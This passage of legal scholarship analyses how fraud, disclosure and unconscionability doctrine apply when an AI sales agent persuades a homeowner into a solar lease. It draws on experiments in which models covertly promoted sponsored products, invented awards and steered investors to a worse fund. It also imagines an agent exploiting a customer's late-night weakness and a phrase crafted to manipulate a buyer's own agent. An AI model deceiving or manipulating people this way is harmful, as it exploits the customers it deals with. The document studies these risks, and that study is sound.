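The homeowner will probably lose her argument that she didn't agree to the clause on page 33 if its wording is clear. She knew she was signing a contract, she could open every page beforehand, and an hour of reading was a manageable burden. Anyone who leases rooftop equipment for 20 years should also expect the contract to cover selling the house. Whether the clause is too harsh is a separate question of unfairness.

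She would have a stronger case against a clause that let the supplier change her payments at will. Knapp argues that someone who gives the other side such a power has not agreed to any particular terms, and he calls this "submission" instead of assent. Her case against the clause on page 33 would also be stronger if her expert re-ran the negotiation and found that the agent included the clause only for customers it expected not to read it, because the supplier could hardly say that it took those signatures in good faith.

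The rising payment is a harder question, because the supplier's best answer to her message on the sixth day is the duty to read. The lease stated the increase, and she could have checked. Under the rules Knapp describes, she must show that the supplier knew of her mistake and did something to conceal the truth or mislead her. If the court counts the agent's knowledge as the supplier's, her case depends on whether the agent misled her by answering with a true remark about the warranty.

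## Deciding whether the person was deceived: fraud and silence

The homeowner can escape a contract she signed if the supplier got her signature by fraud, and she can also claim damages. To win damages for fraud, which lawyers also call deceit, she has to prove five things:

1. The supplier made a false statement.
2. The statement was material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable person making the decision.
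3. The supplier had scienter: it knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth.
4. She relied on the statement and was justified in doing so.
5. She suffered a loss as a result.

Gergen's *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (2018) calls the older form of this wrong "an intensely personal tort", in which one person tried to get into another's mind. A salesman who does this has to know the facts, guess what the customer believes and think of a lie she will accept. Most of the five elements fit a wrongdoer who works this way.

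### True statements that mislead

A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads because the speaker leaves something out. If a seller says that builders repaired the roof last year but doesn't mention the leaks since then, a court can treat the remark as false. Gergen borrows Craswell's (2006) explanation that one statement can convey several things, some accurate and some not.

No human speaker can foresee everything a listener might infer, so courts usually consider what a reasonable listener would have understood. An AI agent that predicts one customer's inferences well could choose a remark that misleads her and almost nobody else, and that remark would count as true under the usual test.

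Courts also tolerate "puffery", vague praise such as "the finest panels on the market". They assume that customers are used to such praise and discount it. Gergen mentions an exception for a claimant who can show that the seller meant the praise to deceive. This exception would matter more if an AI agent could tell which customers take praise literally.

### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a shop's AI assistant can steer people. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They randomly made a fifth of the books on offer "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

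| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

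Detection accuracy is the share of the books a shopper named as promoted that were sponsored. Shoppers who noticed no bias scored zero. The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Hiding the promotion made the models less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as on the search page.

Salvi and colleagues also classified the models' tactics. The percentages below come from the condition with open promotion and no labels, and the last column shows how the rules on false statements apply.

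| Tactic | Difference in use | Likely treatment in fraud law |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing an award or inflating a rating | 3 points more for sponsored books | False statement |
| Stating unverifiable praise as fact | 43 points more for sponsored books | False statement, if the praise is untrue |
| Superlatives and emotional language | 96 points more for sponsored books | Puffery |
| Linking the book to the shopper's tastes | 65 points more for sponsored books | Usually opinion |
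| Adding caveats and warnings | 55 points more for other books | Usually opinion, sometimes a half-truth |
| Giving a flat, minimal description | 42 points more for other books | Silence |

The caveats and flat descriptions, which fraud law barely covers, best predicted a sponsored choice. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this does not prove that those tactics caused the choices. Outright inventions, the clearest fraud, were rare.

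Although the instruction to hide the promotion looks the most dishonest, a hidden motive is not in itself a false statement. A shopper could point to a false statement if she had asked whether anyone was paying for the recommendation and the model had denied it. Otherwise, she would have to argue that the model implied its advice was impartial. The condition with labels is the furthest from fraud because the researchers told people about the promotion, yet more than half still chose a sponsored book. A rule that stopped all deception might therefore leave most of this influence in place.

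### Details that matter to only one person

The materiality requirement keeps trivial errors out of court. A seller who gets the colour of a cable wrong has not defrauded anyone, because no reasonable buyer would care. Human sellers rarely know which odd detail will win over a particular customer, so when they lie, it is mostly about things that matter to everyone, such as price and quality.

An agent might discover that the homeowner would love panels made in the town where her father worked, and falsely tell her that the supplier's panels were made there. American law already covers this, since the Restatement (Second) of Torts also treats a fact as material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that this listener cares about it. The rule helps her only if the court counts what the agent inferred as the supplier's knowledge.

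### False statements that no human knew about

The scienter requirement assumes a speaker who makes few enough statements to know which are false. An AI model can make a great many. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

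The researchers rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate, but changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to rely on facts and evidence. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In another test, a second model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 drafts. This made two open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on average and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combinations of settings.

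The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A supplier that trained an agent to sell and never told it to lie could therefore still mislead thousands of customers, without any employee knowing which statements were false.

If the supplier's managers knew that 30 per cent of what the agent told customers was wrong and kept the agent running, a court could find them reckless, because recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. Recklessness is harder to prove against managers who never checked. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a jury could infer fraud if auditors had closed their eyes to suspicious accounts, but a supplier's managers may have had no warning signs as obvious as those accounts.

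*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes objective standards instead. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to take reasonable care. The paper applies these standards to defamation and copyright, but they carry over easily to fraud.

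Ayres and Balkin argue that courts consider a speaker's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom, since people would be afraid to speak if they were liable for every careless falsehood. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no such freedom or fear. They also think that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

One objection is that a deployer could still fear liability for honest mistakes and disclose less. Gergen describes a Wyoming case, *Snyder v. Lovercheck* (1999), in which the seller of 2,000 acres of wheat land said he thought unwanted rye affected only about 100 acres, but it turned up on 1,800. The buyer lost his fraud claim because he lacked clear and convincing evidence, which most American courts require for fraud. If honest mistakes had made the seller liable, he might have refused to answer, and the buyer would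 have learned less. This objection is weaker for a supplier whose agent can check a fact and add a qualification in seconds.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal would change results because, according to Gergen, most American states do not allow a claim for negligent misstatement when the statement concerns a contract the two parties are about to make. But the proposal's care standard could leave a gap, because a supplier that took every reasonable precaution might owe nothing for its agent's lie. The presumption about intention may not close that gap, since intending a result is different from knowing that a statement is false.

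A court might infer what the agent knew from its conduct, much as Gervais and Nay describe for intent. If a re-run showed that the agent made a false claim only to customers who could not check the claim, the agent probably had the information it needed to know the claim was false.

### Who may believe what

Gergen thinks American courts went wrong on justifiable reliance. They used to ask whether the speaker intended this listener to rely on the false statement. In the middle of the twentieth century, judges and scholars relaxed that requirement so that predictable but unintended victims could sue. Later judges compensated by asking whether a reasonable person would have believed the statement. A fraudster can now escape liability by persuading the court that his victim was foolish to believe him. In *Porreco v. Porreco*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a woman had been unreasonable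 to trust her fiancé about the value of her engagement ring, which was a fake.

This rule protects honest sellers from customers who interpret their words in ways nobody could have predicted. Gergen finds that it saves sellers work in checking the facts, wording a statement carefully and learning about the listener. All three take much less effort when an AI agent does the talking. An agent that has exchanged messages with the homeowner for nine days already knows a lot about her, so the supplier has much less need of protection from her peculiarities.

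Gergen also thinks that crude tricks do limited harm to society because they take little effort to carry out or avoid. This argument was more convincing when a trickster had to spend time finding gullible people. An agent can try the trick on everyone at once, so everyone has to be on guard.

He would return to the older question of whether the speaker meant to exploit this listener. This would help the homeowner, though she would have to show what the agent was trying to do. Some evidence also suggests that tailoring is less powerful than people fear. In the 2025 political experiments, giving the models information about the listener added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Tailoring may matter more in shopping, since Salvi and colleagues found that linking a book to a shopper's tastes was one of the better predictors of her choice. But most of the danger could come from the number of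 claims.

English law gives more protection to people who are easily fooled. It is no defence that the victim should have spotted the fraud, according to the official summary of the Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025). English courts also presume that a lie likely to persuade someone did persuade them, and defendants find this presumption very hard to rebut.

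### When the victim is a machine

In that case Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, sued in London, alleging that traders and others had deceived it. Between 2012 and 2015 it had paid about £1.4 billion on 4,170 claims for refunds of dividend tax, none of them valid. A clerk had processed the claims mechanically, without thinking about what the documents meant, so the judge had to consider whether anyone, or anything, had relied on them.

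The judge, Andrew Baker, accepted that a computer system can rely on a false statement. Suppose an online form has a box that applicants tick to confirm some fact, and the system rejects any form without the tick. The system's designers relied in advance on applicants telling the truth, and the system completes that reliance each time it accepts a form. Baker thought the same reasoning could apply to a clerk who checks boxes without thinking.

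SKAT still lost in the Commercial Court, which found that SKAT knew claimants were not making the statements it complained of and had designed a system that paid them anyway. SKAT's controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". The law firm Dechert, in *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), reports that the Court of Appeal will hear the case in March 2027.

The homeowner could be in SKAT's position if she had her own AI agent and the supplier lied to it. Baker's reasoning depends on designers having decided what a tick would mean, and nobody decides that for each sentence a language model reads. Dechert warns that firms that can't explain how their systems rely on information will struggle to prove fraud. But an expert could give her agent the true statement instead of the false one and see whether it still recommended the lease. The result would be better evidence of reliance than most human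 victims can offer.

A supplier might manipulate her agent without lying to anyone, by finding and using a harmless-looking phrase that makes the agent recommend the lease. This would be different from telling the agent something false. Dechert draws the same distinction between exploiting a system and deceiving it from the SKAT case.

### Tracing the loss to a lie

A claimant also has to show that the false statement caused her loss. In *Bastian v. Petren Resources* (1990), investors in oil and gas partnerships claimed they had been lied to about the managers' honesty and competence. They lost the case because they did not show that bad management, rather than a fall in the oil market, had caused their losses.

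A court can most easily decide whether someone was deceived when the speaker told one or two important lies. An agent may make hundreds of claims, some of them false, that each influence the customer a little. Under a draft Restatement that Gergen describes, a lie counts if the decision depended on it or if it would have been enough by itself to produce the decision. Each of the agent's false claims may be too minor to meet either test. A court could instead consider the false claims together and ask whether the customer would have signed if the agent had made only the true ones.

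A deceived buyer may sometimes have lost little. Salvi and colleagues let people swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, and the conditions did not differ significantly. After people learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. A shopper who proved that the model had invented an award might therefore still fail to show that she was worse off. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, and a real shop would probably promote whatever earned it the most.

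### Keeping quiet about what one knows

Someone who says nothing usually commits no fraud, even if they know much more than the other side. American sellers generally have to disclose hidden defects they know about, but they don't have to look for them. Buyers have more freedom to stay silent, as in the classic U.S. Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817).

In February 1815 a British blockade was keeping tobacco cheap in New Orleans. Hector Organ heard privately that Britain and the United States had made peace, and he went to buy tobacco from Laidlaw & Co. A member of the firm asked him whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ bought 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco before the news became public, and the price soon rose by 30 to 50 per cent.

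Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to volunteer the news. He thought it would be hard to limit the opposite rule "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But neither side could say anything that would mislead the other, and the Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had misled the seller.

*Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (Kronman, 1978) gave an economic reason for allowing such silence. People will pay to find things out only if they can profit from what they learn, so the law should let them keep quiet about information they gained by deliberate effort. Someone who learns a fact by chance needs no such incentive. On this view Organ's case was rather weak, since he heard the news from an acquaintance whose brother had brought it from the British fleet.

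Later economists added a distinction between productive information, which creates wealth, and redistributive information, which only moves it from one person to another. A survey result showing copper under a field is productive information. Organ's news was mostly redistributive, because everyone would have known it within hours. *Mistake in Contract* combines the two distinctions and concludes that when information is gained by effort, the law should protect it if it is productive but require its disclosure if it is redistributive. Otherwise people would waste money trying to learn things slightly before others did.

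Suppose the supplier's agent works out from the homeowner's messages that she will probably move within five years, so the clause on page 33 is likely to cost her a lot. The agent found this out with almost no effort, though hardly by luck. The supplier can say that it needs to recover the high cost of building the agent. That is a fair argument for letting it keep quiet about, say, a better way to predict how much sunlight a roof will get, but it does not justify silence about the homeowner's misunderstandings, because using them only moves money from her to the supplier.

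Marshall's reasoning has the same problem. The homeowner wrote the messages, so she has everything the agent read, but she cannot draw the same conclusions from them. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele's theory of secrets deals with this better. As *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law* summarises it, courts require disclosure of "deep" secrets, which the other side does not suspect exist. They also require it for "shallow" secrets if the parties start from such different positions that they do not have an equal chance of finding out.

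A duty to reveal everything an agent inferred would overwhelm customers with disclosures. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts has a narrower rule that fits better. It treats a party's silence as a false statement if that party knows that speaking would correct the other's mistake about what the written contract says. This rule doesn't depend on how either side got its information, though it again requires the supplier to know of the mistake.

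### Consumer law that needs no intent

Craswell notes that consumer protection statutes often prohibit misleading statements or require sellers to disclose information. The main American one, the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans "unfair or deceptive" practices and does not require scienter. The Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decision, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. Only the Commission can enforce the Act, but the states have similar statutes, and most of them let consumers sue.

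In the book experiment, an invented award would be deceptive whether or not anyone at the shop knew about it. The hidden promotion would probably be deceptive too, since shoppers would reasonably care whether the assistant was working for a sponsor. The labelled promotion would probably not be deceptive, although it worked almost as well as unlabelled promotion.

The reasonable consumer is still an imagined ordinary person, so a remark that misleads only one customer might not count as deceptive. But when a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the very ill, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. If an agent writes for one person, this test would naturally extend to how someone with her knowledge and beliefs would understand the message.

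The ban on unfair practices does not require deception. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A court deciding what consumers could reasonably avoid has good reason to consider how capable the agent was. This test could cover some persuasion by true statements, but only if the consumer ends up substantially worse off.

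### The solar lease

Everything the supplier's agent told the homeowner was true, so most of the messages it sent her over nine days cannot be fraud. It was allowed to praise the panels, emphasise the savings and choose the moment when she was most receptive. She has no complaint under these rules unless its selection of facts left her with a false belief.

Her best evidence is her message on the sixth day about the fixed payment, but much depends on exactly how the agent replied about the warranty. If it wrote "Yes, and the warranty lasts just as long," it made a false statement that confirmed her mistake. If it wrote "You may also like to know about the warranty," it changed the subject, and she would have to argue that a reasonable customer would take the reply as agreement, or rely on the Restatement's rule about silence.

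Her mistake was plainly material, and her loss would be the increases she did not expect. Scienter is harder to prove, because the court would have to impute the agent's knowledge to the supplier or adopt something like Ayres and Balkin's standard. Even then, an American court might hold her failure to check the lease against her. An English court would be less likely to do so if she proved fraud.

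She would probably do better under a state consumer statute. She could argue that the agent's reply was likely to mislead a reasonable person who had just written what she wrote. What the supplier knew would matter much less. If she had understood that the payments would rise and signed because the agent was so persuasive, she would not have been deceived, and she would have to claim that the bargain was unfair.

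## Deciding whether the bargain was unfair: unconscionability, undue influence and capacity

Suppose instead that the homeowner read all 41 pages, knew the payments would rise, and signed because the supplier's agent was so persuasive. She agreed to the lease and nobody deceived her, but she still has three possible defences. Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract or clause. Undue influence lets a person undo a deal that someone pressured her into, or that she made because she trusted someone who abused that trust. Incapacity protects people who cannot judge a deal for themselves, such as young children.

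Judges developed these defences for unequal parties, so the defences do not depend on the two sides having similar abilities. They do seem to depend on gross inequality being rare, because otherwise courts would have to cancel a great many ordinary contracts. They also seem to depend on the inequality leaving signs that the stronger party and a judge can see, such as great age, poor English or a salesman who refuses to leave. AI agents may make gross inequality common and leave none of these signs.

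### Unconscionability

The best-known American case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (D.C. Circuit, 1965). Ora Lee Williams bought household goods from a furniture store in instalments. An obscure clause spread each payment across everything she was still buying there, so she owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. She had paid on time for nearly five years, according to Farr's *The Other Walker Thomas* (2023), and by April 1962 she owed only $164. She then bought a stereo for about $515 and soon fell behind, and the store claimed the right to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

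The court described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. The lack of choice is called procedural unconscionability, and the one-sided terms are called substantive unconscionability. To assess the first, a judge considers whether the buyer, given her education, had a reasonable chance to understand the terms, or whether the seller hid them in fine print. To assess the second, a judge compares the terms with the business practices of the time and place. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the store's contracts were unconscionable.

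The signs of weakness in this case were easy to see. The back of the stereo contract listed the name of Williams's social worker and her government payment of $218 a month, on which she supported herself and seven children. One judge still dissented. He thought she seemed to know exactly where she stood, and he worried about the effect on thousands of other instalment sales.

*Bounded Rationality, Standard Form Contracts, and Unconscionability* (Korobkin, 2003) reports that most American courts require both an unfair process and unfair terms, although a few have struck out outrageous terms without finding anything wrong with the process. Many courts, including California's, use a sliding scale, so the worse the terms are, the less procedural unfairness the buyer has to prove, and vice versa. A large capability gap could therefore help the homeowner even if her terms are only moderately bad,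 provided the judge accepts the gap as a procedural flaw.

### The trouble with "bargaining power"

Judges usually discuss such gaps as inequality of bargaining power, which has never been enough by itself to cancel a contract. Stone (2024), in *The Inequality of Bargaining Power Principle*, quotes an official comment on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, under which unequal bargaining power alone does not make a contract unconscionable. But a gross inequality combined with very one-sided terms may show that the weaker party had no real choice.

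In England, Lord Denning tried to establish a general rule about unequal bargaining power in *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974). The rule would have protected people who made very unfair contracts without independent advice, if their own need, ignorance or infirmity, combined with pressure, had badly weakened their bargaining power. Other English judges soon rejected it as unworkable, according to *Inequality of Bargaining Power* (Barnhizer, 2005).

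Barnhizer thinks American courts have the same trouble. They have no agreed way to tell which party has more bargaining power or how much more is too much, so they rely on a few fixed facts about the parties, such as wealth and social class, even though bargaining power has many sources and can shift during a negotiation. He warns that small businesses and middle-class consumers may get no help even when they are in a weak position. In *The Incoherent Role of Bargaining Power in Contract Law*, Helveston and Jacobs (2014) argue that courts should stop using the concept, since no court has properly defined it and nobody can measure it.

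Helveston and Jacobs sort the courts' approaches into three tests, and the homeowner does badly on all of them:

- **Could she have made a similar deal elsewhere?** Yes, because other companies lease solar panels.
- **Could she negotiate?** Yes. The agent wrote the lease for her and could have changed it in minutes.
- **Does she belong to a group that courts regard as weak?** No. She owns a house and writes clear messages.

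A judge using these tests would probably treat her as the supplier's equal. The second test is especially misleading here, because a chance to negotiate helps her little against an agent that negotiates much better than she does.

Stone's account of bargaining power explains the homeowner's weakness better. A party is stronger the more the other side thinks it would lose if the deal fell through, and the better the party can judge or influence that belief. After nine days of messages, the agent may know quite precisely how much she wants the panels, but she has no similar way to find out the lowest price the supplier would accept.

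A capability gap is at least easier to measure than bargaining power in general, because an expert can re-run the negotiation with a weaker seller and compare the results. But Helveston and Jacobs's criticism would still have some force. If the re-run showed that the agent gets twice as many signatures as a good salesman, a court would have no legal standard for deciding whether that is too many.

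### Which terms the market can be trusted with

Korobkin argues that courts should worry less about sellers' bargaining power and more about which terms buyers pay attention to. He starts from the economists' argument for enforcing standard forms. Suppose a full warranty costs a seller $10 to provide and is worth $15 to buyers. In a competitive market every seller will offer it, since those who don't will lose customers. Even a monopolist will usually offer it, because it can raise the price by more than the warranty costs. So bargaining power does not explain why forms contain bad terms.

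He attributes this to buyers' bounded rationality. They compare products on a few features, which he calls salient, and ignore the rest. Sellers compete on the salient features, which nearly always include price, and save money by making the ignored terms worse. Asking buyers to initial each clause won't help much, because a person can notice dozens of clauses without being able to weigh them all.

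Korobkin therefore wants courts to enforce terms that a significant number of buyers weigh, unless there is fraud, duress or serious harm to outsiders. He wants them to refuse to enforce any other term if the buyer clearly proves that it harms buyers more than it benefits the seller.

An AI agent causes two problems for this proposal. Korobkin relies on many buyers seeing the same term, but a lease written for one homeowner has only one buyer, who may not have read it. The agent can also influence which features are salient to her. If it keeps talking about this month's electricity bill, she may give little thought to what she will pay in year 15, even though price is the feature Korobkin most trusts the market to control.

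### What the solar lease costs

The homeowner pays $210 a month, or $2,520 in the first year, and the payment rises by 2.9 per cent a year. Over 20 years she pays

2,520 × (1.029²⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.029 ≈ $67,000.

This is nearly three times the cash price of $24,000, but the comparison is unfair to the supplier, which has to wait years for most of the money. A fairer comparison uses present value, meaning what the future payments are worth on the day she signs. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, with each year's payments treated as one sum at the end of the year, the present value is

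2,520 × [1 − (1.029 ÷ 1.07)²⁰] ÷ (0.07 − 0.029) ≈ $33,300.

On this measure she pays 39 per cent more than the cash price. The two sides' experts would argue about the interest rate. At 5 per cent the lease costs 66 per cent more than the cash price, and at about 11 per cent it costs the same. She is therefore paying roughly what she would pay if she borrowed $24,000 at 11 per cent, except that she doesn't own the panels at the end and the supplier may have to maintain them. Most of the extra cost comes from the yearly increase in payments. At the 7 per cent rate, a lease with a fixed payment of $210 would cost only 11 per cent more than the cash price.

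A court probably would not intervene over the price, because courts that have done so have usually faced a much larger overcharge. In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), for example, a New York court reduced what a couple on welfare owed for a freezer. A salesman had sold it to them at their home for $900, although it was worth at most $300. The solar lease is also quite an ordinary way to buy on credit, and the homeowner had nine days to compare it with others.

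The clause on page 33 is much harsher. If she sells the house after five years and the buyer doesn't take over the lease, she owes the remaining 15 years of payments at once, about $53,700. If she paid them on schedule, they would be worth only about $31,400 to the supplier at that point, again discounted at 7 per cent. The supplier would therefore be about $22,000 better off if she moved than if she stayed, and it would still own the panels.

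Under Korobkin's test, she could argue that this clause costs her more than it benefits the supplier. A supplier with thousands of leases can easily absorb a few that end early, whereas she would have to find a very large sum just as she was moving house. A court could strike out the clause and enforce the rest of the lease. If it was satisfied that she had no real chance to weigh the clause, it could do this without deciding anything about the agent's abilities. If she read and understood the clause, the gap in ability matters again.

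### Undue influence and the signs of pressure

In June 1964 police in California arrested a schoolteacher, Donald Odorizzi, on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had not slept for 40 hours when his principal and the district's superintendent came to his apartment. They said they wanted to help him and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They also said they would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he did not resign at once. He resigned. A court dismissed the charges the next month, and he asked for his job back.

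In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal held that these facts, if he could prove them, might amount to undue influence. The court described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It usually involves both a vulnerable person and excessive pressure, but the court thought extraordinary force could be enough, since "the match is equally out of balance" when someone uses such force on a person of normal abilities.

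This sentence probably helps the homeowner more than any other in American law. But the judges admitted that courts had rarely considered excessive strength, since few cases had set aside a bargain won by persuasion without lying. They listed seven signs of excessive persuasion and said that several together could justify calling it excessive. The table applies the signs to an agent that was patient and polite throughout.

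| Sign of excessive persuasion | The solar agent |
|---|---|
| Discussing the deal at an unusual or unsuitable time | It replied whenever she chose to write |
| Completing the deal in an unusual place | She signed online, as many customers do |
| Insisting on finishing at once | It let her take nine days |
| Stressing the terrible consequences of delay | It did not mention any |
| Using several persuaders against one person | She dealt with one agent |
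| The weaker party having no outside adviser | She had none, but could have found one |
| Saying there is no time to consult an adviser | It told her to take her time |

At most one of the seven signs is present. Most of the seven are signs of hurry. In one case the judges discussed, an estate broker arrived at a woman's house at one in the morning with four other people and said he needed her signature before daylight. Human persuaders probably hurry people because a victim who is given time may sleep, calm down or talk to a friend, and because the persuader has other things to do. An agent that can answer every new doubt at any hour has much less reason to hurry anyone.

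The court said the school district would have acted properly if the superintendent had seen Odorizzi in his office during working hours, explained his choices and let him think overnight. The solar agent easily met that standard.

The definition is another obstacle. If the agent gave the homeowner many accurate reasons to sign and she found them convincing, it *did* convince her judgment. She would have to show that it wore her down, or that a weakness in her thinking explained her decision better than the reasons did.

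She might do better arguing that she trusted the agent as an adviser. Most cases of undue influence involve a confidential relationship, in which one person justifiably relies on another's honesty and loyalty. The judges in *Odorizzi* would not presume such a relationship between an employer and an employee, particularly when they were negotiating the end of his job and each could be expected to look after his own interests. Buyers and sellers are usually expected to look after their own interests too. But if the agent called itself her energy adviser and asked about her family's finances, she would have some reason to say it had invited her trust.

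### Weakness that the stronger party can see

Australian courts treat similar cases as unconscionable conduct. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), an elderly couple mortgaged their property to guarantee the debts of their son's company. The Federal Court of Australia's *Unconscionability* describes them as Italian immigrants in their seventies with limited English and little formal education. The bank's manager went to their home to get their signatures and did not explain the document, according to Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio*. A summary by the law firm Legal Helpdesk Lawyers adds that they had no independent advice, wrongly believed they were risking only $50,000 and, unlike the bank, did not know their son's financial position.

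The High Court set the guarantee aside because the Amadios were under a "special disability" and the bank had taken unfair advantage of it. Neither part of this reasoning fits the homeowner well. Being worse at negotiating than an AI agent is not a special disability if nearly everyone is. And while the bank could see the Amadios' weakness, a salesman reading the homeowner's messages would see a sensible adult asking good questions.

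The visible signs can decide a case. The High Court of Australia's *Garcia v National Australia Bank Ltd* (1998) describes how a wife who had guaranteed her husband's business debts failed at trial with an argument based on *Amadio*. To the bank she had appeared to be "an intelligent articulate lady with a professional position" who was signing voluntarily, and nothing gave it reason to suspect otherwise. (The trial judge granted her relief on a different ground.)

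An AI agent might notice weaknesses that no bank manager could. Suppose the homeowner writes more slowly and asks simpler questions late at night, and the agent learns to bring up the lease only then. Stone thinks people have a duty not to exploit weaknesses they had reason to know about or discover, even if they did not know. If a court attributes to the supplier what its agent detected and used, her weakness was visible to the supplier. If the court considers only what an employee would have noticed, the supplier is in the same position as Garcia's bank.

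### An experiment with two index funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested how far an AI adviser can lead people into a bad deal in an ordinary, polite conversation. Each investor first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index and differed only in their fees. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3 per cent.

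Whatever the market did, the better fund depended only on how much someone invested per period. Someone who invested 50 units kept (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units from each purchase with the first fund, before any growth, and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with the second. Someone who invested 100 kept 89.2 with the first and 91.2 with the second. The first fund was better for investments of up to 66 units, and the second for 67 or more.

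Some investors chose alone. Others first chatted with an adviser randomly assigned to promote either the better fund or the worse one. The AI adviser was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and the researchers told it which fund to promote but not how. In one version, they presented the AI as the chatbot of the investor's bank. They told the investor that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose, but not which fund earned the bonus. The human advisers earned a commission if the investor chose the fund they were promoting.

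| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| AI, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| AI, presented as the bank's, with its interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary people | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| People who said they worked as financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Of the 300 people who had no adviser, 63.7 per cent chose the better fund. The neutral AI cut that share by 29.3 percentage points when it promoted the worse fund and raised it by 23.6 points when it promoted the better one. Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference either way.

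When promoting the worse fund, the bank's AI persuaded 13.6 percentage points more investors to choose it than ordinary human advisers did. Its advantage over professional advisers was much smaller. With both AI versions combined, 34.8 per cent of investors chose the better fund, compared with 38.4 per cent of those advised by professionals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, it gives no good reason to think that this small model was far better than a human professional at selling a bad fund.

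The results cast more doubt on the two assumptions about rarity and visible signs. People who invested at least 67 units per period were hardly a vulnerable group, since 87.7 per cent of them chose the better fund without advice. Fewer than half chose it when either version of the AI promoted the worse fund. A judge would not have seen pressure in the conversations, since investors most often sent just one message. The AI discussed fees in about 91 per cent of its conversations and rarely appealed to its own authority.

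Investors were also fairly satisfied with the bad advice, rating the neutral AI 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one. Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal similarly did not notice that a weaker agent had got them worse prices. Customers may therefore take a long time to bring complaints about such bargains to court.

The experiment weakens Korobkin's reasons for trusting the market with salient terms. The funds differed only in their fees, and the conversations were mainly about those fees, yet the AI still led many people to the wrong choice. They paid attention to the price but could not easily work out which fund charged less.

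It would be hard to call the worse fund unconscionable, because the loss was often small. Investors who put in 50 or 100 units per period lost only about 2 per cent of what the better fund would have paid. A bank that did the same to a million customers would still make a great deal of money.

Greubel and colleagues classified the AI's arguments by subject, not by whether they were true, so some may have been false statements that fraud law already covers. The stakes were also low. Participants earned £4.46 on average, and the homeowner would presumably think harder about a 20-year lease.

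### Capacity, and the comparison with children

Capacity is an absolute threshold, so the other side's ability normally makes no difference. The judges in *Odorizzi* described a range of weakness, from a person who understands nothing, to one who understands something but cannot make a binding contract, to one who is merely tired, ill or upset enough to be open to undue influence. The homeowner is outside this range because she is an alert adult who understands leases.

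In England, a person who lacked the mental capacity to make a contract can usually escape it only by showing that the other party knew, or should have known, about the incapacity.

In most American states, people under 18 can cancel most of their contracts, although they have to pay a reasonable price for necessities such as food. The adult on the other side stays bound unless the child cancels. Even a clever 17-year-old who made a fair deal can cancel it, because the court considers her age rather than her judgment.

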